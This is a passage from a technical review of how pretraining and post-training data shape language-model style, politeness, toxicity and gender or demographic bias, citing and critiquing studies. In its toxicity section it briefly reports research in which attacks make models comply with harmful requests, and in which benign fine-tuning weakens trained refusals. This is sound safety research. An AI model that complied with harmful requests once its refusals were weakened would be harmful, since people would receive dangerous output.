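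Using a human baseline from the same genre can change even the direction of a result. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, counted the "not X but Y" construction, another supposed sign of AI writing, in text from three Claude models and in human text of the same genres. The human rate ranged from 1.2 per 10,000 words in encyclopedia articles to 17.2 in argumentative essays. In speeches, the models used the construction about twice as often as people did (33.5 against 14.9), but in informal answers to questions they used it much less often (1.3 against 8.2). An average over all genres would have hidden both differences. However, the samples were small, and neither difference would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of genres tested. The human speeches were also much older than the models' text.

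### Why models overuse "delve"

*Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) identifies 21 words, including "delve", "intricate" and "underscore", that became much more common in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason and that ChatGPT also overused when writing abstracts. The paper considers whether the overuse comes from the pretraining corpus, the fine-tuning examples, the model's architecture or algorithms, the scientific context of the prompt, or human feedback.

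ChatGPT's overuse of these words probably doesn't come from its pretraining corpus. OpenAI hasn't published the corpus, but the words were far rarer in news, Wikipedia and scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's output. The researchers also didn't find that any national variety of English favours these words, which counts against the theory that the overuse reflects the dialect of the raters AI companies hire.

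*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B by giving both the first half of 9,853 abstracts from 2020. The base version used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the instruction-tuned version used it 51.4 times. The rate for "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. Of the 814 words that the instruction-tuned version used significantly more often than the base version, 813 were also more frequent than in the real second halves of the abstracts. Both versions had the same prompts and pretraining, so neither the scientific context nor the pretraining corpus can explain the increase by itself.

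This leaves fine-tuning on example answers and training on human preferences, both of which separate the two versions. To test preferences, Juzek and Ward showed people pairs of machine-written abstracts of similar content and length, one of which contained many more of the overused words. They recruited 400 participants from countries in the Global South, where AI companies often hire raters. After excluding careless participants, they had 4,039 choices, of which 52.4% favoured the abstract with more overused words. When that abstract contained "nuanced", only 46.6% of choices favoured it, perhaps because people had come to recognise the word as a sign of AI.

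A preference of 52.4% seems far too weak to explain an 84-fold increase in "nuanced", but preference training can magnify it. In the usual formulation, training maximises the reward r minus β times the model's divergence from its starting point. If π₀(y) is the starting probability of text y, the best solution is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

In the standard model of paired choices, raters choose text A over text B with odds of exp(r(A) − r(B)). The solution therefore multiplies the model's odds of writing A rather than B by the raters' odds to the power 1/β. Rater odds of 52.4 to 47.6, or 1.10, raise the model's odds 2.6-fold when β is 0.1, a common setting, and about 120-fold when β is 0.02. A slight preference could therefore produce very large overuse, but only if training holds the model loosely to its starting point. Juzek and Ward did not train a model on their ratings, so their experiment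 supports this explanation without proving it.

### Causes of mode collapse

Mode collapse is a broader form of the same problem, in which a model's outputs concentrate on a few typical answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues, whose 2025 paper on the subject Mahapatra cites, attribute it to raters who favour familiar text. Suppose raters reward typical text in proportion to its log-probability, so that r(y) = u(y) + α log π₀(y), where u(y) is everything else they value. Substituting this into the solution above gives

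π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β)·exp(u(y)/β)

The first factor has the same effect as sampling the starting model at a temperature of β/(α + β). If α equals β, this temperature is 0.5. A 70/30 split between two equally good answers then becomes 84/16, even when the user samples at temperature 1.

A preference for typical text could explain the overuse of stock phrases. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* found "one of the most" 2,787 times in its machine text and 870 times in its human text. The same preference doesn't explain the overuse of "nuanced", which the base model almost never used, because it would have favoured more common words. Raters must have favoured "nuanced" specifically, or the example answers must have used it often. The two kinds of overuse probably have different causes, even though both appear during post-training.

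Another proposed cause of the assistant style is training on the output of earlier models. OpenAI's davinci-002 has a data cutoff of June 2021, before such output was widespread, and its style was close to that of human text. But the base version of Llama 3.1, with data up to December 2023, was even closer. In the comparison by Nieth and colleagues, the models nearest to human text were generally Apertus and the Qwen models, although of the two, only Qwen's developers trained on other models' output. Machine-written text in the pretraining corpus is therefore not enough to produce the assistant style. Machine-written example answers in post-training might be enough, but none of these comparisons tests that.

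The prompt also affects style. When Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the long system prompt that ChatGPT used, its style was closer to that of newer OpenAI models than to its own style with a short prompt. In Boggia's tests in Italian, a one-line instruction reduced the "not X but Y" construction by half to nearly three-quarters. Prompts don't fully control style, though. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that even when people asked models for only minimal edits to an essay, the share of adjectives rose by 40–87% and that of pronouns fell by 31–56%. Human editors typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%.

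Post-training therefore seems to be the main source of the style, and the prompt can strengthen or weaken it, but the evidence doesn't show which stage of post-training is responsible. Mahapatra cites a finding by Kirk and colleagues that training on human feedback reduces diversity significantly more than fine-tuning on examples does, which suggests that preferences matter most for mode collapse. For overused words, the most direct test would be to measure how often one model uses them after each stage of post-training, as Gadhia and colleagues did for gender with Olmo 3.

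### Grammar and competing forms

A model's grammatical choices also depend on frequencies in the corpus, sometimes indirectly. English speakers accept "she gave the library the books" but not "she donated the library the books". The second sentence is simply absent from the corpus, as are countless acceptable sentences, and nothing there marks it as wrong. According to one theory, statistical preemption, people learn to avoid it because they keep encountering "donated the books to the library" where the other form would have worked equally well, and conclude that the other form is unacceptable. A rival theory, entrenchment, holds that frequent use of a verb in any construction makes new uses of it sound worse.

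Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, tested whether base models show the same pattern. They measured surprisal, which is a word's log loss in bits (with base-2 logarithms), and calculated

ΔS = average surprisal per word of the unusual form − average surprisal per word of the usual form

For LLaMA-2 7B, ΔS was 2.41 bits for verbs that strongly favour one form, such as "donate", and 0.33 bits for verbs that take both, such as "give". Across individual verbs, ΔS correlated with human judgements at 0.79. Among verbs of similar overall frequency, ΔS was 2.36 bits where a single rival form dominated and 0.91 bits where none did. This favours preemption over entrenchment as the main influence. It also suggests that models can partly distinguish sentences that are missing because people avoid them from those missing because they are rare.

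To test cause and effect, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 model on sentences in which they had changed how often ten verbs took each form:

| Change in the fine-tuning sentences | Resulting change in ΔS (bits per word) |
|---|---|
| Usual form made three times as frequent | +0.73 |
| Both forms made equally frequent | −0.43 |
| Unusual form made three times as frequent | −0.29 |
| Ten other verbs, balanced data | +0.03 |

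The preference moved in the expected direction each time, and untargeted verbs hardly changed. The +0.73 shift should be compared with the −0.29 shift, because both came from tripling one form, whereas the −0.43 shift came from equalising the two. Tripling either form changes the ratio between them by a factor of three, so a learner that tracked only this ratio should move equally far in both directions. Tripling the usual form instead moved the model's preference 2.5 times as far as tripling the other form.

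Guo and colleagues take this as support for preemption, in which an established form suppresses its rival. They acknowledge that the pretraining corpus could also explain it, because the usual form already dominated there. Extra examples of the usual form would then reinforce what the model had learned, while examples of the unusual form would have to counteract it. One result is hard to explain by frequency alone. Equalising the two forms had a larger effect than tripling the relative frequency of the unusual one, even though equalising raises that frequency only 2.3-fold for a verb that takes its usual form 70% of the time.

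The experiment shows that changing the share of a form in the training data can shift a model's grammar for particular verbs, and that the size of the shift can't be predicted from the new share alone. It used one small model and changed the model's preferences after pretraining, so it can't show how those preferences first formed.

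## Politeness, rudeness and toxicity

Politeness depends on small choices of wording, such as "could you" instead of "can you". If base models match the frequency of these choices as well as they match other features of English style, they should be about as polite as the text they continue. Any extra courtesy in an assistant should then come from post-training. Hardly anyone has tested these predictions directly. The evidence about rudeness is much better, because researchers have trained models on corpora with different amounts of toxic text.

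### Measuring politeness

The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson distinguished two kinds of politeness. Positive politeness builds rapport, for example by complimenting the listener or showing interest in them. Negative politeness avoids imposing on the listener, for example by hedging, apologising or asking indirectly.

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013), in *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*, collected politeness ratings for over 10,000 requests written by Wikipedia editors and users of Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. Five people rated each request on a scale from very impolite to very polite, and the researchers standardised the scores so that the average request scored 0. They used a program to find 20 kinds of wording in the Wikipedia requests. Requests that expressed gratitude averaged 0.87. Those with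 "could you" or "would you" averaged 0.47, compared with 0.09 for those with "can you" or "will you". Requests with "please" averaged 0.49 when the word was in the middle of a sentence and −0.30 when it was at the start, where it often introduces a command.

Hedged requests averaged just 0.14, and 28% of them were among the politest quarter of requests, compared with 25% of requests in general. Counting hedges is therefore a poor way to measure how polite a text is. A classifier that used all the markers did better, distinguishing the politest quarter of Wikipedia requests from the least polite with 84% accuracy, close to the 87% for a new group of raters. But on Stack Exchange its accuracy fell to 68%, against 81% for people. Such a classifier could easily mislead anyone using it to compare a model's replies with a corpus of many registers.

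### Models compared with people

*Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) tested whether models choose polite replies in the same situations as people. In each scenario, someone asks the speaker for an opinion on a performance that the speaker privately rates from 0 to 3 hearts. The speaker wants to be informative, kind, or both, and chooses from eight replies that combine "was" or "wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". The models answered each scenario 30 times at temperature 1, and Zhao and Hawkins compared their choices with those of people in an earlier study. Because the comparison is with people, the results don't show how closely the models resemble their training corpus.

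| Model | Correlation with people, base | Correlation, post-trained | Mean squared error, base | Mean squared error, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.052 | 0.061 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.043 | 0.080 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.034 | 0.023 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.028 | 0.033 |

The two large base models already ranked the replies much as people did, so most of this ability seems to come from pretraining. Post-training improved the correlations slightly but increased the error in three of the four pairs.

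One possible reason is that models tend to make all-or-nothing choices. Zhao and Hawkins found that in most scenarios a model kept giving the same reply, while people's choices were spread over several. If 60% of people choose one reply and 40% choose another, a model that always gives the more popular reply has a mean squared error of 0.04 across the eight options, hardly better than the 0.049 from choosing at random. If post-training makes a model's choices more concentrated, as in mode collapse, the error can rise even while the ranking improves. The study doesn't report how concentrated the base models' choices were, so this explanation is a guess.

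In a further experiment, 156 people and three post-trained models wrote their own replies. Other people preferred the models' replies in 66% of comparisons. But when the speaker liked the performance, the models used more negative politeness, such as hedging, than people did, and a listener might take hedged praise for criticism. Zhao and Hawkins suspect that training models to be harmless causes this, but they tested no base models in this experiment. The preferred and rejected replies also did not differ significantly in politeness strategies, so the evaluators don't seem to have been rewarding hedges.

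Preference training can add hedges when the judge is another model. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines a model that describes images, before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains directly on preferences between pairs of answers. A language model supplied the preferences. After DPO, the model used "seems to be" 4.1 times as often, "likely" 2.6 times as often and "possibly" 1.2 times as often. These hedges express doubt about a picture rather than concern for someone's feelings, so they count as negative politeness only in form.

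No published study appears to have compared the politeness of a corpus with that of a base model's continuations. Mahapatra's essay experiment comes closest. On average, its base and post-trained models used hedges at 0.83 times the corpus rate and apologies at 0.005 times. The low rate of apologies probably reflects context shift, because writers rarely have reason to apologise in an essay on renewable energy.

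### Changing the amount of toxic text

Researchers usually measure toxicity with the Perspective API, a classifier that scores text from 0 to 1 by how likely people are to find it profane, insulting or threatening. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, used it to remove documents from C4, a web corpus, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each filtered version. They gave each model sentence openings from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a test set for toxic output, and recorded how often at least one of 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more. They also fine-tuned each model to recognise toxic text. The last column gives the average result on four test sets, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

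| Documents removed | Data kept | Harmless prompts with a toxic continuation | Toxic prompts with a toxic continuation | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (score below 0.06) | 92% | 49.6% | 87.8% | 90.1 |
| None | 100% | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9 |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | 40.3% | 81.1% | 88.1 |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | 34.8% | 71.3% | 87.5 |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 87.3 |
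| Score above 0.3 | 61% | 19.8% | 55.0% | 84.3 |

Less toxic training data led to less toxic output, but not proportionally. About 24% of the corpus scored above 0.5 for toxicity. After the researchers removed all of it, 30% of harmless prompts still led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. Counting prompts this way makes the model look more toxic than it is. If all prompts were alike, only 1.4% of continuations would have to be toxic to produce that figure, compared with 2.1% for the unfiltered corpus. By that estimate, the filtering cut the rate of toxic continuations by only about a third.

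One reason is that the filter scores whole documents, so a rude passage can remain in an otherwise mild page. A model can also build an insult from ordinary words. Similarly, *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that image generators trained without unsafe images still produced them, apparently by combining elements of safe ones, at rates from 9.6% to 23.1% depending on the set-up.

Filtering also made the models worse at recognising toxicity, even though they all received the same fine-tuning to recognise it. The loss was small except under the strictest filter, where most of it came from DynaHate, a set of hate speech written to be hard to detect. Recognition on another test, ToxiGen, hardly changed. Some of the loss may come from training on less text, since the strictest filter also lowered scores on unrelated questions by 2.7%. But having less text can't explain the whole loss, because removing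 the *least* toxic 8% of the corpus improved recognition.

### How toxic data affects later training

If a base model will only be used to build an assistant, its toxicity after post-training matters more than its toxicity before. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the amount of C4 text constant and added different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, so that 4chan posts made up 0% to 25% of the corpus. They trained one-billion-parameter Olmo models on these mixtures, then tried several ways of reducing the models' toxicity. One was steering, which finds a direction in the model's activations that separates toxic from harmless text and shifts the activations away from the toxic side during generation. The table gives average toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100.

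| Later step | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

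In every case, the model trained on some 4chan text started out more toxic but ended up less toxic. The benefit was greatest when 4chan made up about 10–15% of the corpus and shrank at higher shares. Recognition of toxic text improved steadily as the share of 4chan text rose.

Strong steering damaged the 4chan-trained model more than the clean one, raising its log loss on ordinary web text to 3.23, against 2.88 for the clean model, so the steering results are less impressive than they look. A fairer comparison uses medium steering for the 4chan-trained model, which gives it a loss of 2.85. It then scores 8.2 on ToxiGen, far below the clean model's 19.8, but 14.3 on RealToxicityPrompts, slightly above the clean model's 13.3. The DPO result is more convincing, since the two models' losses were almost equal (2.73 and 2.71). Li and colleagues also tested resistance to attacks designed to make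 a model comply with harmful requests. With strong steering, 38.5% of attacks succeeded on the 4chan-trained model and 46% on the clean one, but the test used only 200 prompts, too few to be confident of that difference.

A low toxicity score can also hide other changes. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that after detoxification training, GPT2-XL used toxic words less often but wrote shorter replies to toxic prompts, and some of its replies were empty.

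### Why a model may need examples of toxicity

The training objective offers a simple explanation for the loss of recognition. A model learns distinctions that help it predict text. In a corpus with many hostile arguments, detecting that a thread has turned hostile helps the model predict the next reply. If hostile threads are almost absent, the same distinction hardly improves its predictions overall, so training does little to teach it.

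Li and colleagues propose a geometric explanation for why toxic data also makes toxicity easier to suppress. Models seem to represent many features as directions in their activations, and because they have more features than dimensions, some directions must overlap. If vᵢ is the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1, its entanglement is

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

Pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity also shifts another feature by vᵢ · vⱼ, the overlap between the two features' directions. An unrelated ability therefore changes by 0.8 units if the overlap is 0.8, but barely changes if it is 0.1. In a tiny transformer with 12 features and four dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, and adding examples of it reduced its entanglement to about the average.

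The evidence that this happens in the language models is weaker. Simple classifiers were about one percentage point better at detecting toxicity from the activations of the model trained on 25% 4chan text than from those of the model trained on clean data. This fits the theory but doesn't measure entanglement.

An experiment on harmful requests also counts against simply removing bad text. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, taught them to refuse harmful requests, and then fine-tuned them on harmless maths problems, which can weaken such refusals. After the fine-tuning, the model trained on only the safest web text complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for one trained on unfiltered text. Adding unsafe text that a model had rewritten to explain its dangers reduced compliance to 33.6%, and adding documents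 showing refusals and moral lessons as well reduced it to 20.0%. Training on text about harm therefore seems to have helped the models refuse harmful requests, provided that the text treated harm critically.

Filtering out a subject gives a different result. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from a corpus, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model performed at about chance on two medical exams, yet it was easier to train to refuse medical questions than a model trained on the unfiltered corpus. In one version, the model could still read the medical words as context but wasn't trained to predict them, so it could learn to recognise the subject without learning to write about it. Nobody seems to have shown that a model can learn to recognise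 rudeness in this way without learning to produce it.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) suggests how to reconcile these findings. Filtering can durably remove detailed scientific knowledge, because a model can't easily reconstruct facts it has never seen. Toxicity is a tendency that requires no precise knowledge, so a model can regain it from a prompt or a little further training. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the evidence from Longpre and colleagues, whose most heavily filtered model still responded to more than half of the toxic prompts with at least one toxic continuation. *RealToxicityPrompts* similarly found that further training on clean text made unprompted text less toxic, but that prompts could still bring out toxic output.

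### What filters remove in practice

Developers commonly filter the corpus and train the model for safety after pretraining. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing sexually explicit and other unsuitable material before pretraining, then training a separate safety model and combining its behaviour with that of a more capable model.

The choice of filter matters because classifiers flag different text as harmful. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones seldom describe their filters in enough detail to reproduce them. They then applied seven filters to sentences about named people in samples of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. One toxicity classifier flagged only 36% of the sentences that another had flagged.

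Quality filters can even raise the share of toxic text. One such filter kept 55% of the sentences but 69% of the toxic ones, so toxic sentences were about a quarter more common in the filtered text. Longpre and colleagues found that removing low-quality pages from the training data increased models' toxic output by roughly 10% on their combined measure, perhaps because well-written books contain a lot of profanity and sex.

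Toxicity filters also removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men. A widely used list of banned words removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Women's share of all mentions fell only from 21.5% to 21.2%, and the quality filter described above raised it to 24.7%. Among Western women, the filters removed mentions of pornographic actors more than those of any other occupation, though this was not among the five most common occupations in the original text. Among Western men, they most often removed mentions of the most common occupations.

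## Gender, occupation and other group associations

Filters that remove more mentions of women than of men change the text from which a model learns who does which job. Frequency matching predicts that a base model will reproduce the associations that remain, but many people think models exaggerate them. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, called bias amplification "one of the best established phenomena" in research on bias in deep learning. The first work they cite for it is Zhao and colleagues' 2017 study of photographs.

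### How the 2017 system chose its labels

Zhao and colleagues' system labelled each photograph with an activity and the gender of the person doing it. For activity o and gender g, their bias score is

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′)

where c(o, g) is the number of images that pair the two, and the sum runs over both genders. This is the score that rose from 0.66 to 0.84 for women and cooking. Across 212 activities, the score of the gender that already dominated rose by 0.050 on average. The rise was 0.072 where one gender had more than 70% of the training images. Men's share of the people serving, for example, fell from 40.2% to 12.2%, and their share of the people tuning something rose from 87.8% to 100%. But only 46% of the activities showed any amplification.

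The system gave each image its most probable set of labels, which can amplify a bias even when the probabilities are exact. Suppose the cook's gender is unclear in 53% of the cooking photographs, and the system gives "woman" a probability of 66% in each of these. It then labels all of them "woman", and women's share of the predictions is 0.47 × 66% + 53%, or 84%, the reported figure. If the system had drawn each unclear label at random with a 66% chance of "woman", the share would have stayed at 66%.

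Nobody counted the unclear photographs, so this only shows that the rule could explain the result. That explanation is more plausible because Zhao and colleagues removed 40.5% of the amplification, with almost no loss of accuracy, without changing the trained model. They constrained only the final choice of labels, keeping each activity's gender ratio close to the training ratio. A language model sampled at temperature 1 draws each word at random according to its predicted probabilities, so the 2017 result gives little reason to expect amplification from it. There is more reason to expect amplification from greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable word.

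### Occupations in Dolma and OLMo

The closest equivalent for text is *How far can bias go?*, by Marion Thaler and colleagues. For each of 220 occupations, they retrieved 100,000 documents from the Dolma corpus and counted male and female words in the sentences that mention the occupation. Female words outnumbered male words for only 28 occupations, and their share was highest for homemaker, at 84.8%. The researchers then had three versions of OLMo 7B write about each occupation. The base version was pretrained on Dolma. They used 23 prompts and four sampling settings and generated 50 texts for each combination, just over 3 million in total.

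The stereotype score measures how far each occupation is from an even split and averages the result:

S = (1/|O|) Σ |pₒ − 0.5|

Here pₒ is the female share for occupation o, and |O| is the number of occupations. A score of 0 means an even split in every occupation, and 0.5 means that each occupation is entirely female or entirely male. A score of 0.25 corresponds to an average split of 75 to 25.

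| Sector | Dolma | Base model | After fine-tuning on examples | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Management | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Protective service | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Healthcare support | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
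| Overall average | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The base model scored 0.35, equivalent to an average split of 85 to 15, and the shift lowered women's share. Its training corpus, Dolma, already under-represents women compared with US employment statistics, so the model is further from the real workforce than the corpus is.

After preference training the score is 0.25, the same as the corpus's, but the model still distorts the corpus's gender associations. The score ignores direction, and this model over-represents women in most occupations. In healthcare support, where Dolma is almost evenly split, its score is 0.37.

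Both sets of post-training data lean male overall. In the fine-tuning examples, 61% of the gendered words that occur with occupations are male. In the preference data, the average imbalance towards men is 12.8% in the accepted answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. Preference training, however, makes accepted answers more likely relative to rejected ones, so if the rejected answers are more male-dominated, it pushes the model towards women, and nothing in the data stops this shift at an even split. Thaler and colleagues suggest this cause but didn't test it by changing the preference data. Gadhia and colleagues' results for the later Olmo 3 models go in the same direction.

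Sampling settings and prompt wording explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share for each of the models. This is compatible with temperature having the full effect that theory predicts, because occupations differ so much from one another. A temperature of 0.7, one of the four settings, should turn a 75/25 choice between "he" and "she" into 83/17. If women's share has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across occupations, moving every occupation by those 8 points in one setting out of four would explain just under 3% of the variation. But averaged over the four settings, the effect is only about 2 points, so temperature can't account for most of the 10-point gap between the corpus and the base model.

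### Does the correction for images apply to text?

Seshadri and colleagues traced most of the apparent amplification in their image generator to context shift. One of their corrections, keeping only the 500 captions closest in wording to each prompt, removes differences of meaning as well as of style. Training captions with the word "president" often refer to the heads of companies and associations, but the generator responded to the prompt with pictures of national leaders. Selecting similar captions reduced the average gap to 6.76 points by itself. When they also dropped captions that state a gender, the result depended heavily on the prompt:

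| Prompt | Gap before matching (points) | Gap after both steps (points) |
|---|---|---|
| "A photo of the face of" a worker | 10.24 | 1.11 |
| "A portrait photo of" a worker | 17.57 | 8.72 |
| "A photo of" a worker "smiling" | 10.77 | 3.06 |
| "A photo of" a worker "at work" | 11.68 | 4.05 |
| Average | 12.57 | 4.35 |

The remaining gap was statistically significant for the portrait and "at work" prompts but not for the other two. The word "portrait" may favour men, perhaps because of whose portraits appear online. If so, part of the 8.72 points comes from another mismatch that the correction did not remove. Since the gap nearly closed when the captions were used as prompts, the generator seems to add little to it.

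The same objection applies to Thaler and colleagues' comparison. Their prompts for the base model, such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]", don't specify a gender, but their corpus counts include every sentence that does. If writers use "female mechanic" more readily than "male mechanic", as caption writers do, the corpus will look more balanced than the passages that resemble the prompts. A model that reproduced those passages faithfully would then appear to amplify the corpus's gender imbalance.

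Two features of the counting tend to exaggerate the rise in stereotyping from Dolma to the model's output. First, a gendered word in a sentence need not refer to the worker. "She called the plumber" counts as a female mention of plumbers, and such mentions pull every occupation towards the general gender balance of the corpus. Second, Thaler and colleagues counted words in sentences in Dolma, but in the output they classified whole texts and discarded any that contained both male and female words. Suppose that women are 25% of the people in a model's texts, and that half the texts mention one person and half mention two, whose genders are independent. Then 15.6% of the texts are all female and 65.6% are all male, so only 19% of the texts that are kept are female. The stereotype score rises from 0.25 to 0.31, more than half of the rise that Thaler and colleagues found, even though women are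 still 25% of the people mentioned.

Real texts won't follow this simple pattern, and the size of each effect is unknown. But all three effects inflate the apparent amplification, so the rise from 0.25 to 0.35 is weak evidence that the base model exaggerates its corpus. The strong correlation across occupations is more reliable. Jobs with a larger female share in Dolma also had a larger female share in the base model's texts, whatever the prompt and sampling setting. The shift towards women after post-training is also more reliable, although part of the first step could have occurred because the post-trained models received questions instead of unfinished statements.

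### Retraining on altered text

A correlation between corpus and output doesn't prove that one causes the other. Biderman and colleagues tested for causation directly with Pythia, whose training data and order are public. They returned four models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to an earlier checkpoint and repeated the last 21 billion tokens of training, or 7% of the total, in the same order but with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also repeated the last 21% of training this way.

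The study measured stereotyping with two tests, WinoBias and CrowS-Pairs. WinoBias uses sentences that pair a pronoun with an occupation, and its score is the share of cases in which the model gives the more stereotyped pronoun a higher probability. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and its score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the more stereotyped sentence a higher probability. Stereotyping fell on both tests at every model size, with only a marginal effect on a general test of word prediction. On WinoBias, the largest model went from favouring stereotyped pronouns to favouring anti-stereotyped ones.

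Since everything else stayed the same, the change in pronouns must have caused the change in associations. If 70% of the pronouns in a corpus are masculine, converting all of them in the last 7% of the text still leaves 65% masculine overall, so a model that matched frequencies over its whole corpus would hardly change. The reversal in the largest model suggests that text seen late in training has much more influence than its share of the corpus, at least on this kind of association. Developers now put midtraining data at this late stage.

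A general shift towards "she" doesn't explain the reversal on its own, because it makes a model less stereotyped about engineers but more stereotyped about nurses. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of job, a model that always chose "she" would score 50%. To score below that, the model must have shifted further for jobs it associated with men. This is plausible, because those were the jobs whose pronouns had changed most, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The swap also left names and nouns unchanged, so "John lost his keys" would become "John lost her keys". A model may learn something different from sentences like that than from ordinary writing about women.

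Kabir, Tahsin and Ananiadou (2025), in *From n-gram to Attention*, ran the reverse experiment by adding stereotypes. They trained small models on about 1.5 million sentences of Wikipedia plus up to 1,000 stereotyped sentences written by GPT-4o, which made up at most 0.07% of the training data. Some of the models were n-gram models, which predict a word by counting what followed the preceding few words in the training text, and the others were transformers. The researchers scored all the models on CrowS-Pairs, where 0.5 is neutral.

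The n-gram models' scores rose by about 1% at most, as one would expect from counting. The transformers divided by size:

| Stereotyped sentences added | Small transformers | Larger transformers of the GPT-2 type |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.433 | 0.513 |
| One third | 0.483 | 0.500 |
| All | 0.524 | 0.491 |

A nine-point rise caused by 0.07% of the data would be a large amplification, but the larger models' scores fell slightly, by less than the variation between differently configured models. These larger models had 12 to 14 million parameters, which is still tiny by current standards.

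It is also doubtful that the scores of such small models measure stereotypes at all. With no stereotypes added, one group of transformers scored 0.34 when trained on Wikipedia from 2018 and 0.47 when trained on the 2020 version, a bigger change than adding stereotyped sentences produced. An n-gram model with simple smoothing, which gives unseen sequences some probability, scored 0.51 when it used one preceding word and 0.26 when it used five. Counting longer sequences can't have given the model a bias against stereotypes, so the score more likely depends on how a model treats rare words and unseen sequences, which differ between the two sentences of a pair. When half of only 2,000 training sentences were stereotyped, the score stayed below 0.5. Kabir and colleagues conclude, perhaps rightly, that a model has to learn the language fairly well before it can pick up a bias.

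They also report that stereotypes about sexual orientation were the most "amplified" and those about nationality the least. The ranking compares scores across categories without measuring how common each stereotype was in the training text, so it shows which preferences were strongest but not whether the model amplified them relative to that text.

### Disease and demography

*Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) compares the associations between diseases and demographic groups in a training corpus, in models trained on it and in the US population. It counts how often the names of 89 diseases occur in the Pile within 250 tokens of words for gender and for racial or ethnic groups. It then measures the probability that Pythia and Mamba models trained only on the Pile assign to sentences such as "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America", averaged over ten wordings. For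 15 diseases, it also uses rates from a US government health survey.

To compare two rankings of the groups they used Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means identical rankings, −1 means reversed ones, and 0 means no relation. Between the models and the real rates, τ was close to zero at every model size. The models' rankings usually agreed better with the Pile, especially for gender, but the match was far from close:

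| Comparison over 89 diseases | In the Pile | In the models |
|---|---|---|
| Top racial or ethnic group | White for 87 diseases | Mostly Black or White |
| Second-lowest group | Indigenous for 86 diseases | Hispanic for almost all |
| Lowest group | Pacific Islander | Pacific Islander |
| Top gender | Male for 59 diseases | Varies, and larger models generally match the Pile less |

Results were no better for diseases that the Pile mentions frequently than for those it mentions rarely, so a shortage of examples doesn't seem to be the cause.

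Chen and colleagues conclude that the models lack grounding in medical reality, but the evidence for race is weaker than it appears. The survey gives the rate of a disease within each group, while the sentence "patients are usually White" concerns each group's share of the patients. In a country with 200 million people in one group and 3 million in another, a disease that affects 5% of the first and 10% of the second has 10 million patients in the first and 300,000 in the second. A model that matched each group's true share of patients could therefore have a low τ. Rankings by rate and by share differ most when a small group has the highest rate, as Indigenous people often did in the survey.

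This objection hardly applies to gender, because the two groups in the survey are about the same size. With two groups, τ is either 1 or −1 for each disease, so an average near zero means the models ranked the two sexes correctly for about half of the 15 diseases, which is what random guessing would achieve.

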